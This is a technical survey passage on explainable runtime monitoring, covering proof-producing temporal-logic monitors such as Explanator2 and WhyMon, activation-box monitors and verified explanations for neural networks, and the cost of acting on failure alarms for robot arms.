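i ⊢⁻ φ if and only if i ⊭ φ

The left side of each line means that a proof exists, marked + for a satisfied formula and − for a violated one. The right side means that the formula is true, or false, at i by definition. The left-to-right direction, called soundness, rules out a proof of a wrong verdict. The right-to-left direction, called completeness, guarantees that every correct verdict has a proof. The researchers checked the theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows.

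### The increase at minute 20

The full rule for the invented controller was G (increase → P≤5 low). In practice the monitor drops the G and checks the rest at every time-point, because no finite record can establish that something will hold forever. At minute 20 the proof of violation has six steps:

1. The record at minute 20 contains an increase, so "increase" holds there.
2. The record at minute 16 contains no low reading, so "low" fails there.
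3. The record at minute 19 contains no low reading, so "low" fails there.
4. The record at minute 20 contains no low reading, so "low" fails there.
5. Minutes 16, 19 and 20 are the only time-points from minute 15 to minute 20, so P≤5 low fails at minute 20.
6. At minute 20 "increase" holds and P≤5 low fails, so the rule fails.

The nurse can look up the first four steps in the patient's record. Step 5 covers the whole window, unlike the air traffic monitor's explanations. The list of time-points may also help the nurse notice that nothing arrived between minutes 16 and 19, which could mean the network dropped a reading.

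A satisfied rule also has a proof. The proof at minute 16 has two steps: the record contains no increase, so the rule holds. It makes clear that the controller complied only because it did nothing.

The proof at minute 20 still omits the low reading at minute 12, which the nurse would probably want to know about. That reading lies outside the window, so the six steps would be the same if the patient's pressure had never been low. In this respect the proof is no better than a fixed alarm message, and the engineer would have to display the last low reading separately.

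### Choosing among several proofs

The increase at minute 20 has only one proof of violation, but many verdicts have several. Lima and colleagues give the example of the formula a S (b ∧ c), where ∧ means "and" and the window runs from two time units ago to one time unit ago. One nine-step proof shows that "b and c" failed at all four time-points in the window. Two six-step proofs use the fact that a failed partway through, which makes everything before that point irrelevant. The researchers' monitor, Explanator2, always returns a proof of the smallest possible size, on the grounds that small proofs tend to be easier to understand.

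The two six-step proofs are identical except that one cites the absence of b and the other the absence of c. Both b and c were absent, but Explanator2 returns only one proof. If b were a low reading and c a doctor's approval, an engineer who read the first proof might repair the sensor and find that the alarm continued.

The smallest proof can also leave out the more important fact. Suppose the hospital uses the stricter rule with "since", and the patient has a reading every minute from 15 to 19, none of them low. At minute 19 the pressure reaches its target, and at minute 20 the controller increases the drug. To prove that ¬target S≤5 low fails, the monitor could show that none of the six time-points in the window had a low reading, which takes seven steps. It could instead show that the pressure was at its target at minute 19 and that there was no low reading at minutes 19 and 20, which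 takes five. The nurse would receive the shorter proof and might assume that the pressure had been low a few minutes earlier. Lima and colleagues say in their conclusion that they are interested in optimising proofs for qualities other than size.

Explanator2 finds the smallest proof without generating every proof. It combines the smallest proofs of a formula's parts, and for each "since" it keeps a list of candidates sorted by size. When a new candidate enters the time window, the monitor deletes every larger one that entered earlier, because those will expire sooner and can never become the smallest. If the formula has failed, at most three candidates are left to compare.

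### From counterexamples to live monitoring

These monitors developed out of model checking. When a model checker finds an execution that breaks a rule, it returns the execution as a counterexample, often a "lasso", which is a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. Engineers may have trouble seeing why the lasso breaks the rule. *WHYMON* (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, 2024) traces its own origins to Explanator, a tool published by Basin, Bhatt and Traytel in 2018 that returns a proof tree for a lasso. According to Lima and colleagues, a student named Yuan found a flaw in the claim that Explanator's algorithm was correct and repaired it by restricting what the algorithm could optimise. Another student, Herasimau, then loosened the restriction and verified the result in Isabelle.

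A lasso describes an entire infinite execution, but a live monitor has only the events so far. In *Computer Says No*, Francalanza and Cini (2020) designed a proof system for live monitors. They argue that a verdict alone is of little use to an engineer, and that an engineer who also gets the whole trace must still repeat the monitor's reasoning. They wanted explanations that give this reasoning without exposing the software's internal workings.

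One example from Francalanza and Cini is a traffic light with the rule "green until orange". If the record is green, orange, the software can prove that the rule holds. If it is green, red, the software can prove a violation. After green, green it can prove neither, so it keeps the unfinished proof and resumes it when the next event arrives. Francalanza and Cini proved that their system is sound, which here means that a finished proof stays correct whatever events follow. The system is not complete. Before the first event, for instance, the light is certain to be either red or not red, but the system can't prove this until an event arrives.

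In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) examine a similar difficulty. Software can't always work out the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first event, "Either a happens eventually or its absence does" is already settled as true, because it must be true of any trace, but neither half is settled. "Either b happens eventually or the absence of c does" also has two unsettled halves, but it is itself unsettled. They solve this by giving each formula two sets of traces, those that settle it as true and those that settle it as false. They show how to build these sets from the sets for the parts, and they checked their proofs in Isabelle.

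Some rules cannot be decided from any finite record. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that a system "recovers only a finite number of times". A monitor can never safely declare this rule satisfied or violated, because the system could still go on recovering forever or stop recovering. Explanator2 avoids such cases by requiring a time limit on every operator about the future, so it can give each verdict once the relevant time window has closed.

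The two proof systems also differ in how they describe a stretch of time. Francalanza and Cini's rules for "until" advance one event at a time, so a long wait becomes a long chain of nearly identical steps. Lima and colleagues believe this is harder to understand, because people think about what an operator means and not about how to unroll it. That seems plausible, although they don't test it on users. Francalanza and Cini suggest shortening the chain by recording only how many times the repeated rule was used.

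### Rules about unlimited data

Explanator2 handles events without data, such as "increase". A hospital has many patients, so its rule would probably read "for every patient p, increase(p) → P≤5 low(p)". Metric first-order temporal logic adds data and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" to the language. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, 2024) extends the proof trees to this logic and presents a monitor for it called WhyMon.

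Data adds a new difficulty because it can take infinitely many values. Under the rules, proving that a formula holds for every patient requires a proof for every possible patient number, including numbers the hospital has never issued. But all values that appear neither in the relevant part of the trace nor in the formula have the same proof, because the monitor cannot distinguish them. WhyMon therefore needs at most one proof for each value that does appear, plus one for all the others.

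Suppose that at minute 20 the controller increases the drug for patients 3 and 7, and that at minute 19 the pressure was low for patient 3 but not for patient 7. The time-points are otherwise the same as before. WhyMon would divide the patients into three groups:

| Patient | Verdict | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | violated | the six steps above |
| 3 | satisfied | three steps: low at minute 19, so low within five minutes, so the rule holds |
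| anyone else | satisfied | two steps: no increase, so the rule holds |

If a formula has several variables, the software stores the groups as a tree that branches on each variable in turn, with a proof at the end of every branch.

A shared trace can make the proofs much longer. The proof for patient 7 must show that "low" fails at every time-point in the window, and every event on the ward creates a time-point. If 20 patients each have one reading a minute, all at different times, a five-minute window contains about a hundred time-points, so the proof would have about a hundred steps, nearly all of them about other patients' readings. The engineer could avoid this by giving each patient a separate trace.

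WhyMon also can't handle rules that compare two variables. Even when neither value appears in the trace, it matters whether they are equal, so a single proof no longer covers all the unseen cases. This excludes the most direct way of writing some common safety rules, such as one requiring two different nurses to confirm a dose.

### Checking the proof separately

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so Lima and colleagues used a separate program for each. The checker receives the rule, the trace and the proof. For the increase at minute 20, it would look up the events in steps 1 to 4, calculate for itself which time-points lie in the window and confirm that step 5 covers all of them. It would then confirm that both halves of step 6 refer to the same time-point. When a proof covers a group of values, the checker processes the whole group at once, so it can finish even though one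 of the groups is infinite.

Lima and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the checker accepts only correct proofs. Isabelle then generated the checker's code, about 1,700 lines, from the verified definitions. The monitor has about 4,500 lines of unverified code. A mistake there could produce a wrong proof, but the checker would reject it. The user still has to trust Isabelle, the compiler and the software that reads the trace. The user also has to switch the checker on, because WhyMon's default mode omits it.

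The checker would be particularly useful to an investigator who distrusts the manufacturer, because anyone with the rule, the trace and the checker can test a proof, even without access to the controller. Bordt and colleagues objected that post-hoc explanations offer no such check. The manufacturer could still choose a convenient proof when several are valid, for example by citing the missing approval instead of the faulty sensor. But it couldn't produce a valid proof that the controller had obeyed a rule it had broken.

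### Time and memory

Lima and colleagues compared Explanator2 with five monitors that return no proofs, using randomly generated formulas of different sizes and a trace of 100,000 events. When the formulas referred only to the past, Explanator2 was about as fast as most of the others and faster than MonPoly and VeriMon, which are built for rules with data. When the formulas also referred to the future, it was slightly slower than the others. It used more memory in both tests because a proof can contain the entire trace. These results suggest that producing proofs takes little extra time when events carry no data.

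Producing proofs slows monitoring more when events carry data. Lima and colleagues ran WhyMon on a log from a Nokia project that collected sensitive information from participants' phones. The rule required data deleted from one database to be deleted from another within a minute. WhyMon processed the log's roughly 5 million time-points in 17 minutes 51 seconds on an Apple M1 computer and found two violations. MonPoly took 1 minute 10 seconds on a slightly rewritten but equivalent rule, making it about 15 times faster. Proofs account for only part of the difference, because WhyMon also reports on every possible combination of values, while MonPoly lists only those it was set to find.

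A rate of 4,700 time-points per second would be ample for many live systems. A ward with 20 patients and one reading per patient per second produces 20 time-points per second, less than one two-hundredth of what WhyMon managed. However, this rate is an average for one rule on one log. It doesn't show the longest delay for a single event, which matters more to a nurse waiting for an alarm.

WhyMon came much closer to falling behind in a second case. Lima and colleagues used it to look for stolen accounts in synthetic data modelled on a Norwegian telecommunications company's login records. Their rule detects a user who logs in from one country shortly after logging in from another. With a time limit of about two and a half minutes, WhyMon took 48 minutes to process 51 minutes of the log, so it could only just have kept up with live traffic. If it had fallen one minute behind, it would have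 needed about 16 minutes to catch up.

The data set contains 31.3 million login attempts over more than a year, or at most about one per second on average. If that rate is typical of the 51 minutes, WhyMon processed roughly one event per second, thousands of times fewer than on the Nokia log. The login rule nests several temporal operators and also uses "for every" and "there is", which probably accounts for much of the difference. The number of events per second is therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor with proofs can run live. A developer would have to time the actual rule on realistic data, including the busiest periods.

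Lima and colleagues recommend using a faster monitor such as MonPoly to find violations in a large trace and then running WhyMon on the part around each one. The proof would come after the verdict and from a different program, so the explanation would no longer be built in. It would still be exact for the part of the trace that WhyMon received, and the checker could confirm it. For the increase at minute 20, the part from minute 15 onwards would be enough. The main disadvantage is delay, which matters less to an investigator than to a nurse.

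### Reasons and causes

A proof gives enough facts to establish a verdict, but it may not show which events caused the violation, which an engineer may need to know to prevent the next one. Francalanza and Cini describe two alternatives to proofs. Bartocci and colleagues (2019) mark on the trace which signals broke a rule and during which interval. Dawes and Reger (2019) describe the general form of the traces that break a rule and measure how far each one missed its time limit. From a measure like this, the nurse could learn that the last low reading was three minutes too old, a number the six-step proof does not include.

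A common test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. Each of the first four steps in the blood-pressure proof passes this test. If the controller hadn't increased the drug, or if there had been a low reading at minute 16, 19 or 20, the rule would have held.

The test gives a different answer for an example that Lima and colleagues use to introduce WhyMon. The rule requires one of an author's managers to have approved a file in the seven days before the author publishes it. On day 10, Charlie publishes file 152. Mallory approved the file on day 0, which is too early, and the proof shows that nobody approved it at either of the two time-points in the window. No approval at those time-points would have satisfied the rule, because Mallory is not Charlie's manager in the record, and Merlin, who was, stopped on day 4. From the proof, Charlie could still reasonably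 conclude that a new approval from Mallory would solve the problem.

The proof correctly gives the missing approval as a sufficient reason for the verdict, but supplying the approval alone would not have changed the verdict. Giving Charlie a manager would not have changed it either, unless the manager also approved the file. The violation had two sufficient reasons, and a proof needs only one of them. An explanation meant to guide a repair would have to identify the combination of changes that makes the rule hold.

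### What a proof takes for granted

A proof takes the rule as written and does not show that the rule is sensible, but it can help people notice a mistake. In the study of stolen accounts, Lima and colleagues wanted part of their rule to mean that a user had not tried to log in since leaving the first country. They wrote this as "the user is not in that country", and defined being in a country as making every login attempt from there. A user who makes no attempts automatically meets that definition, so the formula was false whenever the user was inactive. The researchers saw that the proofs cited the absence of login attempts where they had expected something else, and rewrote the rule. Missing parentheses also led to unexpected proofs, which pointed to events in the future instead of the past.

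The researchers could make these discoveries because they knew what they had meant to write and were looking at short traces. A nurse responding to an alarm might not notice a faulty rule. The monitor would return a correct three-step proof of compliance for the tenfold increase that the five-minute rule permits.

A proof, like a bare verdict, is only as accurate as the trace. The checker uses the same trace as the monitor, so if the trace is wrong, the checker would accept a valid proof of a false statement about the world. A proof can still draw attention to something odd in the data. WhyMon reported many suspicious changes of country by one user, who accounted for about 45% of all entries in the data set. Lima and colleagues suspect that the data was generated incorrectly or that the account belonged to an administrator, but they couldn't tell which from the proofs.

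A proof explains why the monitor raised an alarm, not why the controller made its decision. If two controllers raise the dose at the same moment, the monitor returns the same proof for both, even if one responded to the patient's blood pressure and the other to a faulty urine sensor. The nurse therefore can't tell from the proof whether the controller will do it again.

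## Monitors and formal explanations for learned components

An engineer can define low blood pressure as a reading under some limit, and a monitor can check readings against that limit exactly. Nobody can write such a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so engineers train neural networks to recognise pedestrians. A temporal rule such as "brake within one second of a pedestrian appearing" is still easy to write, but the monitor would have to rely on the network to detect the pedestrian.

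Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list the ways an object-detection network can fail. It can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or get an object's type or size wrong. A monitor can't detect these errors directly because the right answer isn't available while the car is moving, so it has to use indirect signs. A second sensor's readings may conflict with the camera's, or an object may vanish from one frame to the next. The monitor can also check inside the network for signs that it is processing an image unusually.

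In 2023, Lukina proposed building a simpler model of the learned controller that keeps only what matters for a given safety rule. A monitor would check this readable model against the rule and report violations to human operators. If the operators changed the rule after inspecting a failure, the monitor would adapt. Lukina outlines the approach without experiments, but researchers have built and tested some of its parts.

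### Boxes around a network's activations

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each neuron in a layer outputs a number, its activation. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) assume that inputs of the same class produce similar activations in the last layers before the output. To build a monitor, they run the training images through the trained network and record, for each class, the interval between the lowest and highest activation of every neuron in a chosen layer. Together, a class's intervals form a box. For a new image, the network assigns a class and the monitor checks whether the activations lie inside that class's box. If any neuron's activation is outside its interval, the monitor replaces the network's answer with a warning that means "do not know".

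Their own illustration uses a layer of two neurons and nine training inputs. Suppose that the two classes are "pedestrian" and "empty road". The boxes are then:

| Class | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| empty road | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

Now the network classifies a new image as a pedestrian, with activations of 0.41 and 0.60. The second activation is 0.09 too high, so the monitor rejects the answer. An engineer could trace the alarm to the second neuron, but an operator can't use that information because nobody gave the neuron a meaning during training. It might respond to dark coats, low sun or an unnamed mixture of features. In contrast, every step of the blood-pressure proof refers to an event or a time that the nurse can look up.

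A box can also miss an unusual combination of activations. Activations of 0.30 and 0.51 would fall in a corner of the pedestrian box because both values occurred in training, but when the first neuron was at 0.30, the second was at 0.45. Cheng and colleagues point out this weakness of looking at each neuron in isolation. Henzinger and colleagues reduce it by sorting the activations into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each. They also tried octagons, which limit pairs of neurons as well as single ones. Checking the test images with octagons in one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes in four layers took 2 seconds, caught more unfamiliar images and gave fewer false warnings. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considers more flexible shapes but also uses boxes, partly because they require less computation.

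To test the monitor, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections (handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs and German traffic signs) and treated the remaining classes as unfamiliar. Monitoring took less than a millisecond per image. Rejecting low-confidence answers instead worked poorly when the network had been trained on few classes. Networks often give high-confidence answers for images unlike any in their training data. When Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on digits, it assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to some digit for about 4,000 of them.

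The box monitor accepts every input used to build it but can reject ordinary new ones. When Henzinger and colleagues also used the test images to build the boxes, the false warnings disappeared and detection hardly changed. This suggests that the false warnings came from a lack of data, although a real developer can't collect in advance the images a system will see in use. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, which was too few, so the researchers had to enlarge those boxes by 10%.

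In 2021, Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger published an active version of the monitor that gathers the missing data during use. In active learning, a person labels the cases that the software can't classify confidently, and the software uses those labels to update itself. If the person confirmed that the rejected image showed a pedestrian, the monitor could extend the second neuron's interval to 0.60. But a new training example can only enlarge a box, so one wrong label would make the monitor accept similar activations from then on. The person also has to judge the image without help, because the alarm doesn't come with a reason.

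### Decision trees that imitate a controller

A decision tree is a more readable abstraction than a box. An engineer can run a learned controller in many situations, record what it does and fit a tree that makes the same choices. Software can then verify the tree by checking each path from the first question to the final action. Lukina reports that Alamdari and colleagues (2020) used trees to approximate controllers that had learned by trial and error, and that the trees revealed safety vulnerabilities. Engineers can also use such a tree as a specification for building a new controller that is correct by design. Lukina says most research on decision trees, including her own, has focused on the usual machine learning measures rather than formal safety.

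A proof about the tree applies to the controller only where the two agree. Suppose a tree matches the blood-pressure controller in 99% of situations, and a verifier proves that the tree never increases the drug once the pressure has reached its target. The controller could still increase the drug after that point in the other 1%. If it makes one decision per second, the proof doesn't cover about 36 decisions an hour. These probably fall mostly in unusual situations, where the tree had few examples to learn from and a proof would be most valuable.

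The hospital could run both models and raise an alarm whenever they disagree. The nurse would then see the path that led the tree to a different action, but this path doesn't explain the controller's action, and the tree may be the one that is wrong. Alternatively, the hospital could let the tree control the drug. The proof would then cover every decision, but the decisions might be worse. Temel (2026) notes in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* that readable controllers extracted from neural networks typically lose some of the performance that led engineers to use a network.

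Temel's own design, TRACE, keeps the network for perception and makes the later steps readable. In one simulated case, a warehouse robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away. The log contained the estimated collision risk, 0.70, and a statement that the robot would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. An investigator could use this record, but it doesn't show why the network classified a shape in the laser scan as a person.

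Temel reports that the software could trace 98.6% of the factors behind its decisions to sensor evidence. This is weak support, because Temel tested it on 500 simulated decisions and set the rate of recording faults in them. Temel also estimated the scores of rival methods without running them. Under another measure, a decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains an action, some alternatives and a rationale, even if the rationale is false.

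### Explanations with a guarantee

Verification software can also work on the network itself. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, describe a system that finds a set of inputs sufficient for the network's decision. If these inputs stay fixed, no change to the others within a stated limit can alter the output. For a model M, an input x and a set A of fixed features, the requirement is

|M(x′) − M(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ that equals x on A and differs from x by at most ε on each other feature

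The number ε limits how much the input can change, and δ is the largest change in the output that still counts as the same decision. For a classifier, δ is zero. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any one feature would break the guarantee.

VeriX goes through the features one at a time. For each, it uses a network verifier to check whether the output could change if this feature and those already set aside varied within the limit. If the verifier proves that the output couldn't change, VeriX sets the feature aside. Otherwise, VeriX adds the feature to the explanation, and the verifier returns a counterfactual, an example of a change that alters the decision. The user gets these counterfactuals without any extra computation.

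The order in which VeriX checks features affects the size of the explanation. Suppose that a controller raises the dose if blood pressure is low, or if urine output is low and lactate (a sign of poor circulation) is high, and that a patient has all three signs. If VeriX starts with blood pressure, it can set that aside because the other two are enough, but it must then keep both of them. If it starts with urine output and lactate, it can set both aside and keep only blood pressure. Both explanations are correct and minimal, but the second is smaller. Finding the smallest explanation generally takes too much computation, so VeriX approximates it by starting with the features that seem to affect the network's confidence least.

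A guarantee of this kind can expose a misleading explanation. Wu, Wu and Barrett imagine a skin diagnosis model whose explanation mentions only lesions, even though the model gives different diagnoses to patients with the same lesions but different skin tones. A verified explanation would have to include skin tone if it was one of the model's inputs and the permitted changes were large enough.

The explanation still doesn't describe what the model does with the inputs. The controllers f = x₁ + x₂ and g = 2·x₁·x₂, which had identical attributions, also have identical verified explanations. Changing either blood pressure or urine output alters the output of both controllers, so both signals stay in the explanation. The counterfactuals do distinguish the controllers, because their outputs differ when blood pressure is normal.

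The choice of ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change, also affects the result. For one handwritten zero, Wu, Wu and Barrett found that changing any combination of pixels by up to 1% could not alter the answer, so there was nothing to explain. At 5%, some pixels had to stay fixed to preserve the answer. A company could therefore choose a limit that produces the explanation it wants. The limit also weakens a comparison with anchors, which are rule-like explanations that allow exceptions. When the researchers placed 1,000 different backgrounds behind each anchor, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations held up. VeriX's explanations are proven, but only for changes of up to 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs, and replacing the background is usually a much larger change.

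Wu, Wu and Barrett also applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway, using images from a camera on the wing. The explanations included the centreline, as expected, and an empty area at the bottom of the image where a line could have been. An expert could find this informative, but the relevance of the empty area is not immediately obvious.

### Run times and network sizes

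The original system took about three minutes to explain a digit and 14 minutes to explain a traffic sign. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced its successor, VeriX+, in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. VeriX+ tests features in batches and splits a batch only when the verifier can't prove that the whole batch is irrelevant to the decision. It also uses the limit ε to choose a better order for testing features, which makes the explanations smaller. The following averages are from their comparison on a workstation. "Plain" networks connect every neuron to the whole previous layer, and convolutional networks scan the image in small patches.

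| Images and network | VeriX: pixels kept | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels kept | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, plain | 187 of 784 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
| Digits, convolutional | 106 of 784 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| Traffic signs, plain | 529 of 1,024 | 615 | 334 | 150 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 of 1,024 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| Photographs, plain | 589 of 1,024 | 438 | 466 | 239 |
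| Photographs, convolutional | 665 of 1,024 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

The networks are very small. The plain digit network has two hidden layers of ten neurons each and is right about 94% of the time. The traffic sign experiments use only the ten most common of 43 sign types. A camera in a car might deliver ten images per second, so about 280 more images would arrive before even the fastest explanation in the table was ready. An investigator could wait that long, but the network under investigation would probably be far larger.

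Faster methods have appeared since. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified version of the network and adds detail where the proof needs it. This took 41% less time than testing features one by one for digits, 36% less for photographs and 56% less for traffic signs. VeriX+ achieved larger reductions on most of its own networks, but the two studies used different verifiers, so it is hard to say which method is faster. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) published VeriX+ at a conference in January under the title *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*. These methods are still far slower than the box monitor.

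### Explanation size as a warning

Wu and colleagues found that the size of a verified explanation can help flag incorrect answers, without anyone having to read the explanation. An explanation is small when most pixels can vary without changing the network's answer, and large when almost any pixel could change it. For the plain digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct answers and 399 for incorrect ones.

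They therefore trained a simple classifier to spot errors from the size of the explanation and the network's confidence. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it was correct for 82% of the digits and 73% of the traffic signs. In use, wrong answers would be much rarer. If a network is right 94% of the time and the classifier correctly identifies 82% of both right and wrong answers, 1,000 images would produce about 49 genuine alarms and 169 false ones.

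Explanation size was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues gave photographs and traffic signs to the convolutional digit network and measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar image has a larger explanation than a random digit. A measure no better than chance would score 50%. Explanation size scored 93% for the photographs and 98% for the signs, outperforming the network's confidence. But traffic signs look very different from handwritten digits, and a safety monitor would usually need to detect subtler differences, such as a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothing.

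An alarm based on explanation size has a built-in explanation in one sense, since the software must find the set of pixels to compute its size. The operator could see which pixels the decision depends on and that there are many of them. This would be a reason to distrust the answer, though it wouldn't help the operator work out the right one.

### Changes in what a model relies on

A monitor can also check ordinary attributions for changes over time. Iriarte, Azoubel and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to port surveillance in *Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models*. Their monitor tracks how a model interprets its input instead of only the input. They tested it in simulated scenarios, including too many obstacles in a port and malicious attacks on vessels, and concluded that it balanced detection and interpretability well but needed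 more powerful hardware.

A drift alarm requires less of an attribution than predicting the model's next decision does. If the model and the attribution method stay the same, a change in the attributions must come from a change in the inputs, and the features whose attributions changed may suggest where to look. The alarm can still miss an important change. If a software update replaced controller f with controller g, the attributions for patients with low blood pressure and low urine output would remain (1, 1), and the monitor would detect the update only if other kinds of patients came in. Because a drift alarm concerns a run of decisions, it is more useful to an engineer who maintains the system than to a nurse with one decision to make.

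### Two similar cases treated differently

*Taming the AI Monster*, by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, gives the overseer something easier to judge. In their example, a university scores applicants for a doctoral programme using the ranking of their last institution, their grades and a test result. An employee named Unica rejects applicants who score below a threshold unless she suspects that the score is unfair. She can't inspect the model, and checking every case by hand would defeat the purpose of automating the scores.

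The monitor looks for an invented applicant who closely resembles the real one but receives a very different score. The scoring program P is fair to a real applicant i if, for every possible applicant i′,

d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ t(d_in(i, i′))

Here d_in measures how different the two applicants are, d_out measures how different their scores are, and t sets the largest difference in scores the university will tolerate for a given difference between applicants. The comparison includes invented applicants because there may be no real applicant with the properties that would expose the problem.

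Suppose an applicant scores 58 and the threshold is 60. The monitor finds that the same applicant would have scored 71 if their institution were ranked one place higher. The university tolerates a difference of at most three points. Unica can understand this finding without knowing anything about the model, and she can confirm it by running the program twice. She still has to decide whether the difference is justified. Baum and colleagues insist that a human make this decision, because nobody can fully formalise what counts as a justifying reason.

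Both this monitor and VeriX check whether a small change in the input could alter the output. VeriX can prove that no such change exists, but it needs the network's internal structure and a lot of time. The fairness monitor uses a guided search and needs only permission to run the program. Any pair it finds is conclusive evidence that the program exceeded the tolerance, but it may miss pairs that exist. It also can't detect a program that treats similar applicants equally badly, and its alarms depend on how the university measures similarity.

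### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

Acting on a monitor's alarms can make matters worse even when the monitor detects failures accurately. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with simulated robot arms. Each robot used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation at regular points, then restarted it from each point to compare letting the robot carry on with trying a scripted recovery. They ran 128,340 restarts. They also calculated the penalty for a third response, stopping and starting again.

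Many alarms could not have prevented the failure. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 had any point at which the robot had a reasonable chance of succeeding by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use the scripted recovery.

The effort lost to false alarms was an even greater problem. One monitor raised an alarm if the robot's hand had hardly moved for some time. The researchers measured effort in resets and assumed that a typical successful attempt takes a tenth as much effort as a reset. Their figures imply that about 137 of every 1,000 attempts fail and that the monitor catches 121 of them, each early enough to save about 0.09 of a reset, or 11 resets in total. It also interrupts about 63 of the 863 attempts that would have succeeded. Each interruption adds about 1.24 resets of effort, or 78 in total, because the robot must start again and may then fail. Acting on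 the alarms therefore adds about seven times as much effort as it saves.

The highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor pays for itself is

p/(1 − p) × d × s/k

where p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures that the monitor catches, s is the saving from each caught failure and k is the cost of each false alarm. For this monitor the result is 1.01%, and its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step could afford a rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%.

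The researchers applied five standard measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and the monitors passed 61 of the 75 tests. But they passed none of the 15 tests of whether acting on the alarms cost less than ignoring them. The detection scores were partly an artefact of attempt length. Every failed attempt ran until the time limit, so a score that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers looked only at the early part of each attempt, the AUROC of the hand-movement monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

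Monitors could still be useful under other conditions. When the researchers weakened the robots so that they failed more often, one monitor gave a net benefit in three of six evaluations. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery also cut the losses from monitoring to between a third and a thirteenth of their original size, though not enough to show a benefit with the stronger robots. More importantly, failures in the simulation wasted time but didn't hurt anyone. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the monitor always stopped the robot before the damage, the break-even rate would rise to about 11% and the same monitor would be worth using. In intensive care, where a missed failure could kill a patient, a hospital could accept many more false alarms.

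The robots in RESCUE responded to every alarm automatically, whereas an operator could look at the scene first. Suppose an operator dismissed nine out of ten false alarms and acted on all the true ones. The effective false-alarm rate would fall from 7.25% to about 0.73%, below the break-even rate of 1.01%, and the monitor would be a net benefit, not counting the operator's time. But if the operator also dismissed three out of ten true alarms, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.71% and the monitor would again be a net loss. A good explanation could improve both of the operator's rates, and a misleading one could worsen them. Benchmarks can't measure either rate, because they compare the monitor's output with a label or a simulated outcome. Wu and colleagues, for example, judge explanations by the number of pixels they contain and leave the question of whether they are useful to people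 for future work.

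## Visual displays and how well people read formal rules

Engineers often claim that people can interpret rules written in temporal logic, but they seldom test the claim. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers from the previous decade that made this claim and found that none of the researchers had asked anyone but themselves to interpret a rule. Other engineers have built displays that let a user explore a verdict step by step, but they have hardly tested these on users either.

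### One column for each part of the rule

WhyMon, the monitor that returns proofs about rules with data, has a browser interface. Lima and colleagues arranged it as a table, with a row for each time-point and a column for each part of the rule. For the blood-pressure rule, the columns would be "if ... then", "increase", "once in the last five minutes" and "low". The user clicks a verdict to reveal the verdicts it depends on, shown in yellow and teal.

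Clicking on the violation at minute 20 would highlight two cells in the same row, one showing that there was an increase and the other that "once" failed. Clicking on the failed "once" would highlight the cells showing no low reading at minutes 16, 19 and 20, and shade the rows inside the five-minute window. If the verdict differed between patients, the user would first choose a patient from a menu. The steps are the same as in the written proof, but the user can stop after any of them.

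Lima and colleagues evaluated the interface with their own case study. In an extract of 150 time-points from the login records, they traced an attempted takeover of one account. The table showed a login from Norway and then an attempt from Romania 39 time-points later, with no attempts by that user in between. They needed four screenshots to present this explanation and had to leave out 35 rows.

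The interface does not handle complicated rules well once a trace has more than 500 time-points. A ward with 20 patients and one reading per patient per second would produce that many in 25 seconds. WhyMon's command-line version has a "light" mode that keeps only the proofs of violations, which would at least give a nurse less to read.

No user study of WhyMon seems to have been published. The case study is good evidence that its developers can use the tool to find mistakes in their own rules, but a nurse would have to read somebody else's rule, probably without knowing the notation.

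### Verdicts before the deadline

TRACE4CPS is an open-source program that draws a system's activities as bars on a timeline and checks temporal rules against them. It used to give the verdict "non-informative" whenever the outcome depended on events after the end of the trace. Eclipse's *Improve feedback of TRACE4CPS's run-time verification functionality*, a proposal on the project's website, pointed out that this withheld information, because the program could have told the user that a rule against something bad had not been violated yet, or that a rule requiring something good had not been satisfied yet.

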